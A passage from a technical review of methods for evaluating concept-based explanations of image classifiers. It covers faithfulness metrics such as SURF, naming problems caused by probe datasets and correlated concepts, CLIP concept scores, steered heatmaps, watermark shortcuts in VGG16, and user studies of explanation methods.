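Other tests use a surrogate, a rule that computes the output from the explanation. ICE, which finds concepts by non-negative factorisation, rebuilds the activation vector from the concepts and runs the original classifier on it. ConceptSHAP trains a small network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores that the viewer sees, so these scores could be wrong without affecting the result. Both tests also measure errors only for the correct or the predicted class.

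The alternative, SURF, uses a sum that a viewer could do by hand. For class i, it multiplies the amount h_k of each concept by the importance α_ik of that concept for the class, and adds up the products:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik h_k

SURF then compares these values with the network's real outputs for all classes. One metric is the average error of the logits. The other converts both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, this share is 0.2. The metrics complement each other because probabilities emphasise the leading class, while logits give every class the same weight.

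Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures themselves with explanations of known quality, for a ResNet-50 that classifies the objects of a dataset called Caltech-101. The best possible explanation used the network's own class weights as concepts. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concept directions too. A sound measure should get steadily worse:

| Measure | Network's own weights | Random importance | Random importance and directions |
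|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's test: same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's test: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF: same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: misplaced probability | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test does not detect random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's test rates the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. The third row shows that agreement about the top class can be almost perfect even when most of the probability is on the wrong classes. SURF's perfect score was guaranteed because the explanation in the first column has exactly the form of SURF's sum, so the check is stronger evidence against the two older tests than for SURF.

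With five concepts per class, the same ResNet-50 gave these results for seven methods:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Misplaced probability | Average logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Many patterns, few active at once | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | MCD with automatically outlined image regions | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | Subspaces from clusters of activation vectors | 0.426 | 2.60 |
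| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | Non-negative factorisation of image crops | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 3.40 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The last three are also no better than the completely random explanation, which had a misplaced probability of 0.883 and a logit error of 3.17. Yet Akash and colleagues found that removing CRAFT's leading concepts strongly affected a classifier, so a method can evidently pass one test of faithfulness and fail another.

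Part of the disagreement arises because CRAFT fits its concepts to one class at a time, while SURF also uses the chain saw concepts to predict the chain saw logit for pianos and elephants. CRAFT's importance scores also weren't designed to be multiplied and added. CRAFT can still show which patterns recur in photographs of chain saws, but its scores don't show how the network arrives at a logit, and they would be a poor basis for explaining why one class scored higher than another.

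Remainders cause a further problem. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full logit, but only with a remainder that nobody can interpret.

The ranking also depends on the task. For a MobileNetV2 that predicts face attributes, MCD had a lower error than the sparse autoencoder, 2.83 against 3.16. For a vision transformer that estimates age, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's.

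SURF also helps in choosing how many concepts to use. The errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily as concepts were added and then levelled off, and the point where they levelled off is a natural place to stop. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly with more concepts, or got worse. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated.

The measure applies only to a network's final linear layer, because the logits are not a sum of an earlier layer's activations with fixed weights. SURF can't assess DRSA in the middle of a VGG16, for example, so random subspaces and edits to the image remain the main checks there.

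### Names that depend on the dataset

A set of concepts may pass these tests and still have the wrong names. Methods such as Network Dissection and Interpretable Basis Decomposition take concept names from a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have marked objects and parts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations of one ResNet18 scene classifier produced with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

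Network Dissection assigned names to 123 units with both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names from one dataset to the other. Unit 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A regression that predicts the classifier's decisions from the marked objects explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. The network was the same each time, so these differences can only come from the images and labels used to explain it.

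The researchers also trained a direction for each of 32 concepts on both datasets. The directions detected their concepts well, scoring an image with the concept above one without it 92 per cent of the time when trained on ADE20k and 88 per cent when trained on Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "rock" the similarity was −0.02.

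In a layer with hundreds of channels, many directions can separate images with rocks from images without them. But detecting a concept is a different task from dividing up a logit. Two directions at right angles can give "rock" very different relevance in the same photograph, as the rotated axes did in the example above, so a high detection score doesn't guarantee that R_k is right.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images.

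They also compared how easily a simple classifier can learn the concepts and the classes from a network's activations. Median precision, corrected for how common each label is, was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. Interpretable Basis Decomposition explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network can recognise bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding a bathtub. It may instead use something that bathtubs and bathrooms have in common, such as white tiles, for which the dictionary has no direction.

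### Concepts that occur together

If two patterns nearly always appear in the same photographs, a detector for one can respond to the other instead. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the class from those predictions. When they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of the three with high confidence when they removed the head as well.

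The researchers then generated images of simple 3D shapes to control how often two shapes appeared together. When a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the model later recognised the torus in 99.5 per cent of uncorrelated test images but was right about the icosphere in only 43.1 per cent. It had learned one of the two shapes and used it to predict both. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy dropped for both, to 66 per cent for cubes and 78 per cent for spheres. Correlating two shapes could also reduce accuracy for a third. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy fell to 45 per cent for cubes and to 81 per cent for cylinders.

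An ordinary test set hides the problem because it has the same correlations as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues suggest two tests that can reveal it:

- Remove the concept from images in which the model correctly found it, and count how often the prediction changes to "absent".
- Compare the accuracy on images with both concepts or neither to the accuracy on images with only one of them. If the second figure is much lower, the model is probably using one concept to predict the other.

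The tests can give conflicting results. On traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 often appear together. The accuracy comparison suggested that the model had learned the digit 1 and was less confident about the digit 2. But removing the 1 hardly changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. The researchers think other correlated features may be involved, which comparing two concepts at a time cannot detect.

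DRSA and MCD fit subspaces without labels, so they cannot learn a label wrongly in this way, but the person who names the subspaces can make the same mistake. If every photograph with a strong score for a subspace shows both white dots and orange bands, the names "white dots" and "orange bands" fit the examples equally well. Scores for photographs with only one of the two patterns can show which name is right.

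### When CLIP supplies the concepts

Many recent methods use CLIP scores in place of human labels. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether its scores respond to a concept that is really in the picture. For each concept, they collected photographs of a class that normally has it, some with the concept visible and some without, and photographs of another class that never has it:

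| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The first three columns of numbers are average CLIP scores. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept scored higher than those with it, so guessing would give 0.50. For example, CLIP's score for "tail" depends far more on whether the image shows an animal that usually has a tail than on whether the tail is visible.

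The comparison is partly confounded by framing, because photographs in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that close-ups tend to have higher scores. Even so, a method that accepts these scores without further checks can report a concept that isn't in the image.

The table covers only whether a concept is present. To test whether CLIP also locates the concept correctly, the researchers broke its score down into contributions from each image patch and compared the resulting maps with outlines of the concepts. The marked and true regions overlapped in 46 per cent of their combined area, compared with 57 per cent for whole objects. Part of the map therefore falls on surroundings that merely suggest the concept.

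The proposed correction, CHILI, gives more weight to the parts of CLIP whose maps overlapped well with outlined concepts in sample images, and less weight to the parts that responded to the surroundings. It helps but leaves most of the problem unsolved. The overlap for concepts rose only from 46 to 48 per cent. In the test of presence, the probability of ranking an image with the concept above one without it rose from 0.50 to 0.60 on ImageNet, and from 0.49 to 0.53 on birds.

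These results raise doubts about how accurately the method of Akash and colleagues locates concepts, although Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test CLIP with red circles drawn on the image. The circles may well improve accuracy, and a comparison with outlined parts, as in the test above, would show by how much.

### Heatmaps that someone has steered

Small changes to an image can make its heatmap show almost anything, as the experiment with Tibetan terriers showed. Chormai and colleagues scaled each false heatmap to the total relevance of the original, so the steered heatmap adds up to about the right total and a conservation check would not detect the change.

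The top PRCA direction preserved the original heatmap, and the false pattern appeared in the positive part of the remainder. The negative part looked like part of the original heatmap with the opposite sign, which helps explain how the steering worked. When the top direction and the remainder are added, this negative part cancels some of the genuine evidence and leaves the false pattern visible. The ordinary heatmap no longer showed the cancelled evidence, although the network still had it.

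Ordinary photographs also have a large negative remainder, so it does not prove tampering. A better warning sign is a concept map that changes completely after a slight change to the image that leaves the logit the same. Earlier work that the researchers summarise links this instability to the curvature of the network's output. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function when computing the heatmap reduces the instability.

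### A checklist

The first checks below need no edited images or new fits. If a set of concepts fails a check, it is best to fix the problem before going on to the next.

1. Measure the remainder. Give its total next to those of the concepts, and draw its heatmap on the same colour scale. If it is larger than the concepts under discussion, or marks a recognisable pattern, the set is incomplete. With DRSA, treat any subspace that nobody can describe as part of the remainder.
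2. Compare the concepts with random ones. Draw several random sets of axes, divide them into blocks of the same sizes, and run the same patch-flipping test on each. Chormai and colleagues averaged three random sets. If the extracted concepts beat a single heatmap but not the random sets, the test gives no reason to prefer them. At the last layer, the SURF errors of a random explanation provide a second baseline.
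3. Remove the concept. Edit the pattern out of the photograph, make a control edit of similar strength, and recompute all the relevance scores. The score of the edited concept should fall clearly, and the others should change little. Include photographs that show only one of two patterns that usually occur together. If the score stays high without the pattern, the name is wrong or incomplete.
4. Use held-out images. Repeat the first three checks on photographs that played no part in the fit, as Chormai and colleagues did with their validation images. Choose the example images for labelling from one set and test the labels on another. If the names come from a probe dataset, try a second one and keep only the names that survive.
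5. Repeat the fit with new random starts and a new sample of images. The DRSA recipe keeps the best of three runs, but the other two are useful for comparison. If the columns of U and V are the directions of the same d-dimensional concept in two runs, their overlap is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by d. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random subspaces with 128 dimensions in a layer of 512 channels have an average overlap of 0.25, so a concept with an overlap of 0.3 has hardly been found again at all.

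## Finding a shortcut and measuring what users gain

Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and VGG16 learned to treat the characters as evidence for a cardboard box. A feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means is called a shortcut, or a Clever Hans feature. Testing the network on more photographs from the same source doesn't expose the problem, because the watermark predicts the label there too.

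An ordinary heatmap can reveal a shortcut that lies away from the object, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The carton watermark is harder to spot because it is usually in the centre of the picture, where the box is likely to be too. Red pixels there could mean that the model responded to the cardboard, the watermark's characters or both.

### Isolating the watermark

Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA on this shortcut, which other researchers had already discovered. They divided VGG16's layer Conv4_3 into four subspaces with high relevance for "carton" and drew a heatmap for each subspace on a few representative photographs. They took the photographs from the training images, which are more likely to contain the features from which the network learned the shortcut. One subspace, S4, clearly marked the characters wherever they stood out.

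To measure how well S4 detects the watermark, they labelled 100 other carton photographs by hand and found watermarks in 42 of them. They scored each photograph by the positive relevance of S4 and calculated the AUROC (also called AUC), the share of pairs in which a photograph with the watermark scores higher than one without. The AUROC was 0.909, so the photograph with the watermark scored higher in about 2,214 of the 2,436 pairs (42 × 58).

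For comparison, the researchers clustered whole heatmaps, a method called SpRAy. They reduced the resolution of each LRP heatmap, sorted the heatmaps into four clusters and scored photographs by their distance from the centre of a cluster. The best cluster reached an AUROC of 0.842, which leaves about 385 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 222 for S4. The most typical photographs of two clusters all had watermarks, so the distance from either centre alone may have missed some watermarked photographs. Clustering heatmaps also depends on where the evidence lies in the image, so Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA's advantage to grow when a shortcut appears in different places.

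With only 100 photographs, the two AUROCs have standard errors of roughly 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference of 0.067 could be partly due to chance. The researchers also knew which shortcut to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice that S4 responds to characters and decide that characters are not a good reason to classify an image as a carton.

### Subtracting the evidence

Once a subspace is known to contain a shortcut, its relevance can serve to correct the logit. Subtracting all of it would go too far, because S4 also contains other evidence, especially evidence against "carton". Chormai and colleagues therefore subtract only the excess over the average:

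corrected logit = logit − max(0, R_4 − mean of R_4)

The mean comes from training photographs of cartons. Suppose it is 2, and someone adds a watermark to a photograph of a safe:

| | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" logit | 11 | 11 |
| "Carton" logit | 9 | 13 |
| Relevance of S4 for "carton" | 1 | 5 |
| Excess relevance | 0 | 3 |
| Corrected "carton" logit | 9 | 10 |

The watermark changes the classification from safe to carton, and the correction changes it back. But the correction removes only 3 of the 4 points the watermark added. Some of the shortcut's effect remains because many of the carton images used to compute the mean also have watermarks, which raises the level treated as normal.

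The researchers tested the correction on cartons and the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding a half-transparent watermark to 25 per cent of the photographs in the other four classes lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the excess relevance of S4 recovered 3.6 percentage points, more than the same correction recovered with any other subspace. Retraining the network's last layer on photographs with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points.

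With 50 validation photographs per class, the test had 250 photographs, 50 of them with added watermarks. The watermarks caused about 15 additional errors. The subtraction corrected nine on balance and the retraining twelve, so the two methods differ by only three photographs. The choice between them depends more on what each one requires:

| | Subtracting excess relevance | Retraining the last layer |
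|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Cartons only | All five classes |
| Knowledge of the shortcut | Someone must recognise it in a heatmap | Someone must be able to add it to other photographs |
| Settings to choose | Layer and number of subspaces | Share of photographs with the shortcut, strength of regularisation |
| Extra work for each new image | LRP back to the chosen layer | None |

Retraining worked better when more of the training photographs had watermarks. Watermarks are easy to paste in, but a shortcut such as a particular kind of lighting would be much harder to add. Subtraction is more attractive for such a shortcut, if a subspace isolates it.

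### What the correction can get wrong

S4 covers a quarter of the layer's directions, so it may include legitimate evidence. If it also responds to lettering printed on boxes, for instance, the correction would count against cartons with a lot of print. The corrected network did as well as the original on photographs without added watermarks, but that test included only 50 cartons.

The same units can also be useful for other classes. Achtibat and colleagues found that, in a related VGG16, the channel for whiskers and web threads also responds to watermarks. The channel contributed to several classes whose photographs contain watermarks: "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net", "can opener" and "safe". Switching it off would remove the shortcut from all of them but could make pumas and spider webs harder to recognise. The researchers therefore suggest correcting each class separately.

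Subtracting relevance from the carton logit does this, but it leaves the shortcut in the other classes. If the VGG16 in the carton test also uses watermarks to recognise safes, a watermarked carton would lose evidence for "carton" but keep evidence for "safe". The test was poorly suited to reveal this error because the researchers added watermarks only to photographs of other objects.

It also helps to check how much a shortcut matters before correcting it. For one photograph of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues switched off, one after another, the 20 channels that contributed most in the watermark region. They concluded that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but was not necessary.

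Another option is to remove the shortcut from the training data. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. A high-resolution heatmap showed that the network sometimes relied on printed characters at the edge of the image, while the coarser Grad-CAM map highlighted only the chest. The network still classified an image as COVID-19 when the chest was blurred and a character was visible, which confirmed the shortcut. Removing the characters from the data made the classifiers generalise significantly better. An ordinary heatmap was enough to find this shortcut because the characters and the lungs were in different places.

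### Can people spot a shortcut?

Achtibat and colleagues addressed this question in their black-border study, which they ran in September 2022 with 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Participants needed no knowledge of AI. Each saw explanations from only one of five methods, with 25 people per method.

The researchers trained two VGG16 networks. For the first, they put a thick black border around training images from 30 classes, which made the border a shortcut for those classes. For the second, they put the border around all training images, so it carried no information about the class. They then explained how each network classified new images with borders. They used only clear cases, where cropping out the border lowered the logit by at least 20 per cent in the first network and changed it by less than 2 per cent in the second. The correct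 answers therefore came from an intervention rather than another explanation.

Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven per network, and said for each one whether the border had influenced the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The CRP group saw the four most relevant concepts, each with a heatmap, example images and a short text label. The other groups saw one ordinary heatmap per image:

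| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Shapley values | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP's advantage in correct answers is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The CRP group recognised 89 per cent of the cases in which the border mattered and 73 per cent of those in which it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. In all five groups, people were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out.

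Neither rating predicted the number of correct answers well. The methods' ranking by clarity was almost the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. LRP was rated clearest, but its group did little better than guessing.

The study is a limited test of concept heatmaps because no participant had to separate two concepts that occupied the same pixels, as the characters and the box do in a carton photograph. The border and the object were in different places, so an accurate ordinary heatmap should have been enough. Part of CRP's advantage may therefore come from faults in the ordinary heatmaps. The Integrated Gradients maps were noisy, and the program for Shapley values removed small regions one at a time, which left most of the border in place each time.

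The participants also knew that the border was the suspected shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this knowledge may have affected the results, and that finding an unknown shortcut needs a separate study. The text labels, which a program wrote and the researchers revised where necessary, may also have influenced the results. A label that mentioned a dark edge could have revealed the answer without the map. Measuring how much each part of the explanation helped would require groups that saw only the labels or only the maps.

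### Predicting what the network will do

The structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues show several sufficient sets of patches and what happens to the class probability when patches are missing. In the user study, people predicted how a network would respond when part of a photograph was covered. All the photographs had more than one sufficient set. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives these averages:

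| Explanation | Correct predictions | Time compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM or I-GOS) | Slightly lower, no significant change | About the same |
| Attention graph, final version | 86% | 70% more |

I-GOS is a heatmap method that searches for a small mask whose removal lowers the class score. The heatmaps did not help people, though they took no longer to read. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps may have misled people by drawing attention to only one of several explanations.

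With an earlier version of the graph, the researchers also found no improvement in people's predictions, and people took 140 per cent longer than without an explanation. They spent much of that time comparing the covered photograph with the many similar images in the graph. The researchers then added interactive arrows that pointed to the images most like the one in the question. Accuracy rose from 66 to 86 per cent, and the time fell by 30 per cent. The graph already contained the relevant information, so the gain came partly from making it easier to read.

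The task also suits the graph because the graph lists class probabilities for partly covered versions of the photograph, and the questions are about other partly covered versions. People can answer well just by looking up the nearest example. Such lookups are still useful to someone who wants to know what happens when a fence or a reflection disappears, but good answers don't show that people could predict the classification of a new photograph. The retrospective gives neither the number of participants nor margins of error for these averages.

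### Doing the network's task

Some user studies ask people to classify the images themselves. The Oregon State researchers tested the early method that compresses a layer into a few features this way. They asked people without special knowledge to tell apart five kinds of similar-looking seagulls. Accuracy was 56 per cent without explanations and 72 per cent with them.

In another study, which used four categories of breast cancer cells, the explanations did not improve people's performance. After a short learning period, people without help did almost as well as the network. An explanation can improve performance only on a task that is hard enough for people, and such tasks are difficult to find.

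Neither result shows how well people understood the network. Someone who recognises gulls well will often give the same answer as an accurate classifier, even if the two use different evidence. The Oregon State researchers therefore suggest showing people several networks of different quality and asking them to predict each network's answers. They would then have to predict mistakes as well as correct classifications, so their own skill at recognising gulls would help them less.

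The researchers also warn against using trust as the outcome. In many of their studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network but didn't improve their predictions of its output, and sometimes made them worse. Trust, confidence and clarity are worth recording, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. But only correct predictions show that an explanation has taught them something about the network.

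### Do the results carry over to other tasks?

Recent work on concept explanations has often measured whether people recognise the concepts. In a 2026 study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to choose the matching explanation from five candidates of the same class. They also described each concept they recognised in one or two words. The researchers then checked whether participants used similar words for the same concept and different words for different concepts.

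This tests whether concepts are distinct and easy to name, which matters to anyone who has to label them. But people could all agree on the name "yellow beak" and still not know whether the network would recognise the bird without the beak.

*FaCT* (2025) reports a study in which 38 participants judged whether concepts from a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, were interpretable, using the ten images that activated each concept most. Some participants saw these images with maps of the pixels that mattered for the concept, and others saw them without maps. This design can separate the effect of the maps from that of the example images, which the CRP study could not do. But the 460 questions were divided among ten groups, so each question received fewer than four answers on average. The study also did not test whether participants could predict what the network would do.

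Herdt and Otero Baguer test their explanations on the network instead of on people. They combine the example images for a class into one picture and check whether the network assigns it to that class. Success shows that the examples contain evidence the network can use, but not that a person would identify the same evidence in them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the main earlier experiments on ordinary heatmaps, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested several attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three practical scenarios and found that the benefit to users varied widely between scenarios. They recommend developing explanations that give people a different kind of information, not just more accurate heatmaps. Concept heatmaps and attention graphs do this, but success with a black border or covered patches does not guarantee success with a watermark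 on a box. The groups that invented CRP and attention graphs also ran the studies that favour them, which is another reason for caution.

A direct test of the argument for concept heatmaps would use a shortcut that overlaps the object, such as the carton watermark. Participants would see photographs with and without the watermark, and predict how the network's answer changes when an editor removes it. One group would see no explanation, and the others would see an ordinary heatmap, concept heatmaps without labels, or the same concept heatmaps with labels. Photographs in which the watermark barely affects the network's answer would show how often each explanation causes false alarms.

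### The cost of reading more maps

Four concept heatmaps were manageable in the CRP study, but four concepts may cover only a small part of a network's evidence. Achtibat and colleagues counted how many channels a person would have to examine in a late VGG16 layer with 512 channels, averaged over 250 images. They also switched off the most relevant channels one by one and recorded the fall in the network's confidence:

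| Target | Channels needed to cover this share of the positive relevance | Channels to switch off for confidence to fall by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

The researchers take the right-hand column as a sign that a few channels are enough for a good overview. Fourteen channels is realistic for a specialist checking an important case, though probably not for someone reviewing hundreds of photographs. But destroying a classification usually takes less information than explaining it, because removing a few essential channels can ruin a prediction that also depends on many others. The remaining channels may also contain the shortcut the reader is looking for.

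Combining related channels into subspaces can reduce the number of heatmaps to inspect. In the carton case, the researchers had only four per photograph. But each subspace may mix several patterns, and a rare shortcut may not get a subspace of its own. For routine checks, it makes sense to look at a few subspaces in representative images first, and examine single channels only where something looks suspicious.

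### Labels that persuade without informing

A short label makes a concept map much quicker to read, but it can suggest more than the relevance scores support. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel responds to cat heads and fur but supplies only 5.8 per cent of the total relevance. The label "cat features" sounds like a full and sensible reason for the classification, so a reader who doesn't see that figure next to it could easily conclude that the network used the right evidence and stop looking.

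A label can also describe a concept correctly without showing how it affects the classification. The same researchers compared four channels in the same layer that all respond to keys or buttons. When the network recognised a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour, and one for rectangular keyboard keys counted against. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel contributed little to either class but a lot to "typewriter keyboard". Labelling all four channels "buttons" would describe their example images well, but a reader could not tell from that label which class each channel supports.

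Some concept maps look convincing because the network was trained to produce maps in the expected places. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model whose training penalises maps that mark pixels far from the named concept. The penalty may teach the network to use the right pixels, but it also makes a map in the expected place weaker evidence that the network discovered the concept by itself. Editing the concept out of the image is a better test than judging how well the map fits its name.

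Labels are more informative when they come with the concept's share of the logit, its sign for the class and a few example images. Showing readers the maps and examples before the label also helps. If they can't suggest a similar name, labelling the concept "unclear" is more honest than making a plausible guess.
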